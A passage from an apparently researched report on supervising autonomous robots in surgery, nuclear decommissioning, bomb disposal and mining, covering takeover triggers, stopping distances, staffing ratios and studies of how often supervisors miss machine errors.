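4. The camera measures the bowel again. If it has moved by more than 3 mm, the software tells the operator to make a new plan. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one.

If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the position slightly and has the robot repeat the stitch. In the live animals, Saeidi and colleagues added more checks. The robot moved more slowly, and the operator had to fine-tune its starting position and approve each firing of the needle, which was the step most likely to do damage.

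The 3 mm trigger is fairly loose. STAR is meant to place stitches 3 mm apart, so a shift too small to set off a warning could still put a stitch noticeably out of place. In the pigs, the operator's stitch corrections averaged 3.85 mm.

The table compares the four operations with a fifth, which a surgeon performed by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments.

| Animal | Stitches | Needle corrections | Time (minutes) | Pressure the join withstood (psi) |
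|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 59.7 | 0.23 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 55.6 | 0.12 |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 65.7 | 1.2 |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 67.0 | 1.2 |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | 25.6 | 1.2 |

In live animals, STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt, compared with 57% for the surgeon. Half of its corrections were at the corners of the bowel. In artificial bowel, it had placed 83% correctly on the first attempt, and its stitches were more evenly spaced than those of surgeons working by hand or with a da Vinci robot. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the lower rate in live animals partly to swelling, differences in body size, and tools that bent under load.

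The researchers tested the joins a week after surgery and concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making joins that don't leak. The pressure results cast some doubt on this. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's withstood 1.2 psi, where the test stopped, but STAR's other two gave way at less than a fifth of that pressure. With four animals and only one surgeon's join for comparison, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support a claim of equal quality. The number of corrections doesn't help explain the leaks, since the join with the most corrections held and the one with the fewest leaked.

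STAR took 36 minutes longer than the surgeon on average. Supervision took about 10 of those minutes, planning took 8.5 and rotating the tool safely took one. The speed limits accounted for some of the rest. Each safeguard kept the animal under anaesthetic for longer, which would be a risk for a patient.

### Gallbladder surgery with language corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes a robot that carried out the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal without human intervention. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which was done outside the body. Electronics360 counts 17 tasks in this phase and reports that the robot took longer than a human surgeon.

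SRT-H learned its movements by imitation, from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other gallbladders. It has two layers, each of which is a *policy*, meaning a learned rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. The upper layer produces an instruction in words for the current task, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a true-or-false flag. The lower layer receives the correction if the flag is true or the task instruction if it is false, and turns that instruction into movements.

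To teach the system to recover from mistakes, the researchers deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrated how to get out of them, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). They set the flag to true for these demonstrations and to false for normal ones. On the test gallbladders, the upper layer corrected several real mistakes. It redirected the tool when the clip applier was about to close on two tubes instead of one, after the tool overshot its target, and after the gripper failed to grasp the gallbladder.

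The corrections are in ordinary language, so a person can give them too. A surgeon could tell the robot to move its left arm a little, without taking the controls, and the system could learn from it. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added dyes that looked like blood.

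Recovering from errors matters more as an operation gets longer. If a robot has a 99% chance of completing each of 17 tasks, and a failure at any of them ruins the operation, it will complete all 17 only 84% of the time (0.99 to the 17th power). To succeed in 95% of operations, it would need to complete each task 99.7% of the time. A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again can reach that figure even if its first grasp sometimes fails.

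However, the upper layer can correct a mistake only if it detects the problem while there is still time to reverse it. The robot can retry a failed grip, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. The researchers write about recovering from small, non-critical mistakes. An SRT-H that operated on patients would need a separate safeguard before irreversible steps, such as the needle approval that STAR's operators gave.

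The 100% success rate also comes from only eight gallbladders, so it can't rule out a failure rate as high as 31%. A robot that fails that often would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. The robot also didn't have to cope with a heartbeat, breathing or real bleeding. Since nobody had to intervene, the experiment didn't test how well a person can supervise such a robot.

STAR was tested on live pigs and SRT-H on excised gallbladders, so neither study provides evidence from human patients. STAR's results are more relevant to supervision in a hospital, because the tissue was alive and the operator had to act, while SRT-H's are more relevant to how much a robot can do without help.

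### How much time a supervisor has

A supervisor can prevent an injury only if there is time to react. If an instrument is moving at 5 mm per second towards an artery 3 mm away, it will reach the artery in 0.6 seconds. A supervisor who needs one second to notice the danger and press a button will be too late, so only an automatic stop can prevent contact.

The supervisor may also need more than one second to react. A robot removing a gallbladder has to approach an artery to clip it, so an instrument moving towards the artery may be doing what it should. Before intervening, the supervisor has to work out that this particular approach is wrong.

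More generally, the distance that an instrument covers before it stops is

stopping distance = v · t + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is how quickly they slow it down. With a speed of 5 mm per second, a one-second reaction and braking of 50 mm per second squared (an invented figure), the instrument travels 5.25 mm, well past the artery. An automatic stop that reacts in 0.05 seconds brings this down to 0.5 mm. For a supervisor in another city whose signals take 0.3 seconds in total, it rises to 6.75 mm.

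The same formula gives a speed limit. The instrument would have to move at slightly less than 2 mm per second for the supervisor in the room to stop it 1 mm short of the artery. Applying this limit throughout the operation would waste a lot of time, so a designer would apply it only near arteries, nerves and other critical structures. The robot then needs accurate positions for those structures. If its estimate of the artery's position could be off by 1 mm, it should treat the gap as 2 mm instead of 3 and slow down further. Neither the speed limit nor the automatic stop protects an artery that the robot hasn't detected.

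### When the robot should pause

A robot may be able to detect when it is too uncertain to continue alone, even though it can't measure how close it is to every possible mistake. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) describe a robot they built that prompts a person to take over when it becomes too uncertain. Without this prompt, the supervisor has to decide when to step in, which requires constant watching and a good sense of what the robot will do next. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funded the research under an award of up to $11.9 million.

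Thompson and colleagues had a robot pull a piece of meat into a given shape. They trained five versions of the same model, which differed only in their random starting values. The five should produce similar movements when the tissue and task resemble the training examples, and diverge otherwise. The amount of disagreement predicted success poorly, but the change in disagreement at the start of the task predicted it much better, with larger drops in successful attempts. If disagreement didn't fall far enough, the robot stopped and a person completed the task by teleoperation.

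The team set the thresholds using 30 attempts and then tested them on 40 more, half on chicken and half on beef. Without intervention, the robot would have failed 21 of the 40. The table shows what happened when the robot monitored disagreement about where to move, how to turn, or both.

| What the robot monitored | Failures caught (of 21) | False alarms (of 19) | Requests for takeover (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
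| Position | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Both | 20 | 9 | 29 |

With position alone, the failure rate for robot and human together fell from 52.5% to 5%. Most of this improvement came from the person, who finished the task in more than half of the attempts. Thompson and colleagues report that the robot could still work autonomously in about 79% of trials, but that figure covers only the 19 attempts in which it didn't need help. Across all 40 attempts, it worked alone in 17.

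A lower threshold for asking catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so designers have to decide what a false alarm costs. Thompson and colleagues suggest minimising

missed failures + p × false alarms

where p is the chance that an unnecessary request causes a failure somewhere else, for example by distracting the supervisor from another patient. Monitoring both signals leaves one missed failure and nine false alarms, for a total of 1 + 9p. Monitoring position alone gives 2 + 4p. Both signals are therefore better if p is less than 0.2, meaning that fewer than one false alarm in five leads to harm elsewhere. For a surgeon who is looking after one patient and one robot, p should be far lower than that, so the more cautious setting makes sense. For someone supervising several robots it might not. The formula also leaves out the possibility that frequent false alarms teach the supervisor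 to ignore them.

A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. When Thompson and colleagues tried a two-armed task without resetting the thresholds, the position signal triggered a request for help in seven of ten attempts, although only one attempt needed it. The rotation signal triggered a single request, in the attempt that needed help. If all five models make the same mistake, no threshold of this kind can catch it.

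### Holding still and handing over

A paused robot must be able to wait safely, and holding still isn't always safe. Saeidi and colleagues moved artificial bowel 3 mm back and forth in their tests to imitate breathing. A needle held still while the bowel moves that far could tear it. The safe state therefore depends on the step. A milling robot can stop its cutter and back away from the bone. A suturing robot with its needle in the tissue might have to let go or move with the breathing, and a robot holding a bleeding vessel closed must keep holding it.

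The robot must also be able to wait safely until the surgeon has taken over. If the surgeon needs ten seconds to reach the controls and understand the situation, a holding state that is safe for only five seconds is too short. This is a reason to plan takeovers step by step before the operation, including who will take control and with which instruments. It is also a reason to pause early. Thompson and colleagues' robot decided at the start of each attempt, when the tissue had hardly moved and the person could continue without undoing anything.

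The handover can cause an accident. If the surgeon's hand control and the instrument point in different directions when the surgeon takes over, the instrument may jump. The system should line the two up first, and should show the surgeon what the robot was trying to do and why it stopped. It also needs rules for handing control back to the robot. STAR's operators routinely handed control back by restarting the automatic mode after each correction, but Thompson and colleagues list this step as a question for future research.

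*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, says that clinical use of autonomous assistance will require real-time fail-safe mechanisms. According to the review, this assistance will likely reach chest surgery later than most other kinds of surgery, because the lungs move and the great vessels are close by.

### What has reached patients

Hospitals use very little of this autonomy. The table gives examples at each level from the 49 cleared robots that Lee and colleagues graded, and shows how many were cleared with clinical test data.

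| Level of autonomy | Cleared robots | With clinical data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 | AquaBeam (prostate), CorPath GRX (blood vessels), Senhance (keyhole surgery), TMINI (knee) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 | TSolution One (knee and hip), Mona Lisa (prostate biopsy), ARTAS iX (hair transplants) |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | None |

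The level 3 robots predate the recent boom in AI. Two were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015. The more recent growth has been at level 2. Where Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA's records, it only helped with tasks such as moving the camera, measuring distances and matching images to the patient. Their search ended in December 2023, so the count leaves out almost three years of clearances. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still used the same percentages in January 2026.

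Patients have had autonomous bone milling and laser eye surgery for years, if "autonomous" means that a machine alters tissue by program under supervision, as Gumbs and colleagues use the term. Under a stricter definition, in which the machine decides its own movements as soft tissue changes, the evidence still comes from animals and models. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI, though its subject is chest surgery and other specialties may be further ahead. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still names STAR's surgery on four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example.

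Camera control may well be the first task that surgeons hand over to robots. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that moved the camera autonomously throughout entire soft-tissue operations in living bodies, which could mean animals or patients. It gave a better view than a human assistant and reduced the reported workload. About 70% of the studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed were about guiding the camera. This task is easy to supervise because a camera pointing the wrong way is a nuisance that the surgeon notices at once, so we can learn little from it about how a surgeon would supervise a robot with a blade.

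### Changing jobs in the operating theatre

*Evolving surgical teams* predicts that surgeons will spend less time moving instruments and more time supervising. They would choose which steps to delegate based on the difficulty of the case and their own experience, and intervene when necessary. For difficult decisions, the article proposes that AI list the options and each one's probability of success, and that the surgeon select or change one before anyone acts on it.

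Other jobs would change too. Scrub nurses, who hand instruments to the surgeon, would help set up automated tasks and oversee robots that pass the instruments. Circulating nurses would coordinate machines that fetch supplies. Because the robot is in the way, anaesthetists would have less physical access to the patient and would depend more on monitoring equipment. The article also predicts new roles, including data scientists, engineers who make the different robots work together, and an "intraoperative autonomy coordinator" who monitors the workflow and calibrates sensors.

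These are proposals, and the article presents no trial of a team organised this way. It cites evidence that, on average, humans and AI working together do worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. Having a surgeon supervise a robot instead of operating could therefore make some operations less safe, even if the robot is good.

A team with more supervisors must also decide who may stop the robot. The article warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker have sometimes ignored colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. A coordinator watching the robot's confidence may notice a problem before the surgeon does, while a nurse at the bedside may be the first to see blood. If either has to persuade the surgeon to press the button, the delay will be much longer than one second. Letting anyone in the room pause the robot would be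 quicker, provided it can wait safely and a surgeon is ready to take over.

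## How robots are supervised in nuclear sites, bomb disposal and mines

A surgeon who supervises a robot is usually in the same room as the patient. At hazardous sites, robots are used to keep people away, so supervisors have to rely on cameras, sensors and radio reports from colleagues. The number of people needed varies widely. A team of operators works on a few grams of debris at Fukushima, a bomb-disposal technician drives one robot, and a controller in Perth, Australia, looks after about 25 driverless trucks.

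| | Debris removal at Fukushima | Bomb-disposal robot | Driverless haul trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Engineers, before each operation | The technician, on the spot | Control room staff, who set up roads and assign work |
| Who drives | Operators, by hand or by starting a program they have checked | The technician | The truck |
| What the operator sees | Video from the device and its surroundings | Video from the robot | A map of the vehicles, but not the state of the road |
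| If the link fails | Work stops | The robot normally stops where it is | The truck stops |
| What a person decides | Whether to advance, grip or withdraw | Almost everything, above all when to disrupt the bomb | Which roads are open, who may enter, how to recover a stranded truck |

### Six weeks without a picture at Fukushima

TEPCO's new robotic arm has not yet picked up any debris. The two samples so far came from a simpler telescopic device with a gripper, which The Japan Times compares to a fishing rod. TEPCO planned to start the first attempt on 22 August 2024 and finish in about two weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal attempt halted at Fukushima Daiichi*.

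Work stopped on the first day, before the device had entered the reactor, because the pipes that push it forward were in the wrong order. Newsday reports that a TEPCO spokesman called this "a basic mistake". The company corrected the order and started again on 10 September.

A week later, during a check before gripping the debris, video from two cameras at the device's tip stopped reaching the remote operations room, as TEPCO describes in *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). The device had two other cameras, but only these two showed the gripper and its surroundings. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports that technicians tried switching the cameras off and on and reconnecting the cables, without success. On 25 September TEPCO drew the device back into its enclosure for inspection (*Status of investigation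 into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval*, 2024). The company suspected that high radiation had shut the cameras down, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024).

TEPCO finished replacing the cameras on 24 October and resumed work four days later. The gripper reached the debris on 30 October, according to the timeline from JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The camera fault had delayed the work by 41 days.

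The operators could still move the device during the fault, since they withdrew it, but they stopped because they couldn't see the result of a command. This is a sensible rule for any teleoperated machine, and the delay mattered little here because the debris had been lying there for 13 years.

The benefit to workers is clearest at the No. 2 reactor's fuel pool, where TEPCO uses a remotely controlled crane, according to Anadolu's *Japan begins removing nuclear fuel from Fukushima reactor* (2026). Japan limits radiation workers to 50 millisieverts in any one year, and a person at the worst spot, where the dose rate is 5 millisieverts per hour, would reach that limit in ten hours. This calculation does not measure the doses TEPCO has avoided. Remote operation never removes all exposure, because people have to assemble the pipes and replace the cameras, so each breakdown brings some of them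 back towards the radiation.

This way of working is also too slow. TEPCO has put off full-scale debris removal until at least 2037 (Japan Today, *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal*, 2026), but it and the government still aim to finish decommissioning by 2051 (The Japan News, *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed*, 2026). Removing 880 tonnes between those dates would mean about 63 tonnes a year, and the machines have so far brought out less than a gram. Bigger tools would help, but I expect operators will also have to hand over much of the repetitive cutting and lifting to automation.

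### One technician and one bomb

In 1972, the British Army began using a remote-controlled vehicle called the Wheelbarrow against bombs in Northern Ireland. The first version could tow away a suspect car. Later ones carried cameras and a disruptor, a gun that fires a jet of water to break up the bomb's circuit before it can set off the explosive.

Bomb disposal is almost pure teleoperation. The technician plans the approach, drives the robot and decides when to fire the disruptor, using a flat picture from a camera close to the ground. Automating the job would be hard because a bomb may be unlike any the technician has seen, and its maker may have designed it to fool the person disarming it. Firing the disruptor is also irreversible, and STAR's operators approved each firing of the needle for a similar reason.

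Bomb-disposal teams often jam radio signals so that nobody can detonate the device by phone, but the jamming can also cut off their robot. A cable avoids this but limits the robot's range and can snag. A robot that loses contact will normally stop, which does no damage in itself, but it may stop right beside the bomb. If the team can't recover it from a distance, a technician in a protective suit may have to approach the bomb, which the robot was meant to make unnecessary.

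If the bomb goes off, the Army loses a robot instead of a person. But the number of wrecked robots doesn't equal the number of lives saved, because a technician can reasonably drive a robot into a situation they would never walk into.

### Twenty-five trucks to a controller

The mining company Rio Tinto runs more than 360 driverless trucks, each able to carry 300 tonnes, at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 km away, and some used to drive trucks.

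The driverless trucks follow set courses inside a gated zone. A vehicle with a driver can enter only if it has high-accuracy GPS and a controller has confirmed by radio that it shows up on the system. The software then puts a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and the trucks slow down or stop to avoid entering the bubble. A screen in the driver's cab shows "permission lines", the routes the trucks are about to take. The trucks also carry lasers and radar to detect obstacles, and every vehicle has an emergency button that can stop the system.

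Nearly all of these protections work without the controller. Someone watching 25 trucks from another city could hardly notice that two vehicles were about to collide and react in time. The controller affects safety mostly through earlier decisions about roads, access and speed, and a bad decision can cause an accident that the truck cannot avoid.

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but wasn't marked on the ground. The driver of the oncoming water cart realised too late where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The state's safety regulator blamed poor procedures for changing roads in the control system (WorkSafe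 WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*).

Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, analysed 53 reports made to the regulator about driverless trucks between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver got in the way of a driverless truck, and seven of these incidents ended in a collision. Several drivers had misread the screen or were looking at it instead of the road. One drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a truck, perhaps because he trusted it to stop.

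Another ten trucks lost their grip on wet roads. A controller can't see whether a road is wet, so people in the pit have to report it. A truck brakes hard when it leaves its lane, which may be the wrong response to a skid. If a truck skids just as a driver is relying on it to stop, the result could easily be fatal.

### Fewer incidents, but how many fewer?

Mining companies have good reason to take drivers out of vehicles. Accidents with trucks, loaders and other haulage equipment caused 13 of the 33 US mining deaths in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*.

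Estimates of how much driverless trucks reduce incidents vary widely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. They cite Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, but its abstract gives an incident rate only 11% lower for driverless trucks than for trucks with drivers. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, the rates averaged 866 and 968 incidents per million hours, respectively.

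Both figures could be right, because the first measures change across a whole site over time and the second compares two kinds of truck. But if driverless trucks had only 11% fewer incidents per hour, switching to them can't explain a 90% fall. Either both kinds of truck became safer for other reasons, or the two figures are based on different definitions of an incident. I wouldn't rely on either figure to measure the effect of automation.

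Incident rates also don't measure severity, and the main benefit of driverless trucks may be that incidents are less severe, since nobody is in either cab when two of them collide. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the site's risks rather than eliminating them. The most common hazard for manual trucks was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road.

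The head of Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines told the BBC that he estimated autonomous trucks had raised productivity by about 15%, partly because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. At another mine, Roy Hill, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). This shows that the system works on a large scale, but without a figure for manual trucks, it doesn't show whether productivity improved.

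### When a stopped truck starts again

Under Western Australia's code of practice, a driverless mining system should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails, and it should be at least as safe as a mine with drivers, even when communications are lost (Department of Mines and Petroleum, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, 2015). The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, even though many controllers now work in them.

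Stopping a driverless machine is easier than working out why it stopped. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a mine failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Everyone assumed that the trucks had lost their connection, so two workers went to drive them away by hand. The trucks were in fact still connected, but the system had stopped them to keep them clear of nearby vehicles that had lost their connection.

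Staff then deactivated the other vehicles. When the last one went off the system, nothing was keeping the trucks stopped. They sounded their horns twice and resumed their previous instructions just as the workers were trying to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other jumped clear as the truck drove past.

According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), the trucks were in "exception" mode, from which they could restart by themselves, rather than the suspended mode that makes them safe to approach. The workers didn't notice the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. Earlier communication problems may have made the workers less wary. In the report, the regulator recommended safe states that people in the field can clearly recognise, and suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control.

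A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 also followed a restart. A reversing truck stopped when the Wi-Fi dropped out. When coverage returned, it detected a parked truck behind it and stayed where it was, but then reversed into the parked truck. Nobody was hurt. *Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of failure involving communications.

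In both cases the machine stopped as it should have and became dangerous only when the link came back or the path cleared. The simplest remedy is to have a person decide when the machine restarts. A truck that has stopped for an unusual reason would then wait until somebody has checked the area and told it to go. This would have kept both trucks still in December 2019, but it would also give controllers more work.

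### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate the *fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, *Fan-out*). The usual formula is

N = NT ÷ IT + 1

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines neglect time (NT) as how long a robot can be ignored before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring its performance back up.

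Suppose a robot can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While it works alone, the supervisor can help four other robots for a minute each, so one person can supervise five robots in total (4 ÷ 1 + 1).

By the same formula, Rio Tinto's ratio of 25 trucks to a controller requires each truck to run unattended for at least 24 minutes for every minute of attention. Some bulldozers need more attention. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a system in which one operator supervises up to four, so each needs to run unattended for only 3 minutes per minute of attention. The operator makes the first push in each strip of ground by remote control and the dozer repeats it, but the operator has to reconnect after 12 passes. This puts a firm upper limit on neglect time, which a formula based on performance alone wouldn't provide, because a robot can be working at full speed while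 heading for an excavator.

A bomb-disposal robot, at the other extreme, can do almost nothing by itself, so NT is close to zero and N is 1. The formula can't give a value below 1, although the work at Fukushima takes several people per robot.

Five robots is the maximum in this example, and it works only if each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. The supervisor is then busy every minute. If all five stop at once, the first gets help immediately, but the last waits 4 minutes, and together they lose 10 minutes of work while waiting.

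If the robots were completely regular, this would happen only once, because the delays would space them out. But real robots need help at irregular intervals. If the 4 minutes and the 1 minute are only averages, and individual times follow an exponential distribution (the standard assumption in queueing theory), a robot waits about 75 seconds for help on average. At any moment about 3.2 of the five robots are working alone, compared with four if their timing were perfect. Four robots with perfect timing would do as much work as these five.

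One way to correct the formula is to add the average waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

N = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If robots wait a minute on average, N falls from 5 to 4 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3. The correction is rough because the waiting time depends on the number of robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a different model in *Fan-Out Revisited*, which they say is more accurate than models that rely on neglect time.

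Neither version of the formula accounts well for failures that have a common cause. Rain makes every road slippery at once, and a network fault can stop a whole fleet. If 25 trucks stop together and one controller spends a minute on each, the last truck waits 24 minutes for help. A mine staffed for an average day will have too few controllers during such failures.

The formula also doesn't account for supervisors' other tasks or fatigue. Controllers answer radio calls, approve access and write reports, and one described the work as "relentless". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations in several control rooms where controllers commonly worked up to six hours without a break because nobody could relieve them. Even without this workload, people who watch machines for long periods tend to become less attentive.

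Accidents can still happen when each person supervises only a few machines. In 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator in New South Wales while a trainee under instruction was supervising three dozers. The regulator found that piled-up material had blocked the excavator operator's view, that the two operators hadn't established where all the dozers were working, and that workers' training was inconsistent (NSW Resources, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*).

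### What carries over to surgery

The differences between these jobs suggest when to hand over control to a machine. A haul truck repeats the same few movements thousands of times in a place that the mine can fence off and map, so engineers can find most of the problems in advance. At Fukushima and in bomb disposal, each task is nearly unique, the view is poor and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Operating on soft tissue is closer to that kind of work, while milling bone is closer to driving a haul truck, because the surgeon can fix the bone in place and map it.

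Surgical teams could adopt some of the rules directly. A surgeon who loses the camera picture should stop, as TEPCO's operators did, even if the controls still work. A robot that has paused should not start again just because the problem seems to have cleared, since an assistant's hands may be in the wound by then. The robot should also show everyone in the room whether it is safe to reach in, and do so more clearly than the trucks' lights did.

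The staffing ratios apply much less well to surgery. If one surgeon supervised two operations, and each robot worked alone for an average of 4 minutes before needing a minute's help, one call in five would come while the surgeon was busy with the other patient. This again assumes random timing. A delay that slightly reduces a truck's production may be too long for a patient who is bleeding. The limit in surgery therefore depends on the longest safe wait, and average workload is a poor guide to that.

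The biggest difference between mining and surgery is what has to happen after the machine stops. A haul truck on a firm, level road can be left overnight until it is convenient to send a crew, but a patient with an open wound still needs someone to finish the operation. The hospital therefore needs a surgeon who can complete the procedure without the robot, with the instruments for doing so already in the room.

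## How well supervisors catch a machine's errors

A surgeon who can finish an operation without the robot still has to recognise when to do so. The surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to overrule the machine, and act before it does harm. An error gets through if any of these four steps fails. A supervisor who managed each step nine times out of ten would let about a third of errors through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, the share caught).

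### Where supervision breaks down

Supervisors can overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from settings such as aviation. Overlooking a problem is partly a failure of *vigilance*, the ability to stay attentive while little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. A surgeon watching a robot mill bone has a similar monitoring task.

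Supervisors may also miss errors when a machine asks for approval too often. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of software agents, who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. The operators of the suturing robot STAR approved each firing of its needle, but there were only about 20 stitches per animal, and they might have checked less carefully after a thousand.

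Supervisors can notice a problem and still misunderstand it. Everyone at the Australian mine in December 2019 noticed that two driverless trucks had stopped, but they were wrong about why, and two workers were nearly hurt as a result. A machine's explanation can make diagnosis harder if it is plausible but wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons could revise their ratings after seeing experts' reference answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, so they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh. However, some of them may simply have deferred to the experts, which would show the same tendency to trust advice too readily.

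A supervisor who suspects an error may still go along with it. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, this is partly because people choose whatever takes the least mental effort and often believe that the technology analyses things better than they can. Rejecting a suggestion takes more effort than accepting it because the supervisor has to come up with an alternative. Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026) write in *Risks of automation in medicine* that exaggerated claims about AI's performance may lead to clinical errors. The Vanderbilt patients whom Wu and colleagues interviewed also worried that surgeons would rely too much on the robot.

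A supervisor may make the right decision too late, for example when an instrument is already millimetres from an artery. Supervisors also need the skill to take over, which they may have lost.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator with the parts they can't automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Because skills fade without practice, an operator who has spent months watching a machine is poorly prepared to take over when it fails.

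The operator also loses track of the situation. A surgeon who has worked on a patient's bowel by hand for an hour has a good idea of how fragile it is, but one who has watched a robot do this has to find out after taking over, possibly while the patient is bleeding.

Bainbridge also found it odd that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Her argument implies that more reliable machines need better-trained supervisors, because the supervisors get less practice dealing with failures.

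Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use AI a lot become worse at critical thinking as well as at the task. Some of their evidence is preliminary or self-reported. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is under way. A surgical robot is more like an agent than a search engine in this respect.

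They also warn of a feedback loop, which could affect robots that learn from their supervisors. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, can learn from a surgeon's spoken corrections. If a tired surgeon stops correcting it and the training process treats silence as approval, the robot will learn to repeat its mistakes.

### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

*The surgeon in the loop* (Morais, Godbole and colleagues, *Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026) tested whether surgeons catch a machine's errors. Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations with overlays suggesting where to cut. The researchers made the overlays themselves, some correct and some wrong. According to a summary of the same title in the newsletter STITCHES (2026), the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones. They made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall.

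These percentages imply about 160 judgements of correct overlays and 231 judgements in total. A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. Overall accuracy is an unfair measure of their performance because it treats rejecting a good overlay as just as bad as accepting a dangerous one, but it shows how little their review achieved.

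To see what such rates would mean in practice, suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. This 5% error rate is an assumption, because a mock AI has no real one.

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 731 | 219 | 950 |
| Wrong suggestions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 761 | 239 | 1,000 |

The surgeon's review slightly reduces the share of wrong suggestions, from 5% of all suggestions to 4% of those accepted (30 of 761). The surgeon also rejects 219 correct suggestions.

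After a rejection, the surgeon has to choose somewhere else to cut and may choose badly. The review removes 20 errors, so if more than 20 of the 239 replacements (about 8%) are wrong, patients end up with more wrong cuts than if the surgeon had accepted everything.

The experiment has serious limits. Nobody was operating, whereas in a real operation the surgeon can move the camera, pull on the tissue and wait for a clearer view, which should make a wrong suggestion easier to spot. Time pressure and distractions could make it harder. The sample was also small, with fewer than four wrong overlays per surgeon on average. Even if every judgement were independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong overlays could be anywhere from about 49% to 72%, and the range is wider if some surgeons were much more trusting than others.

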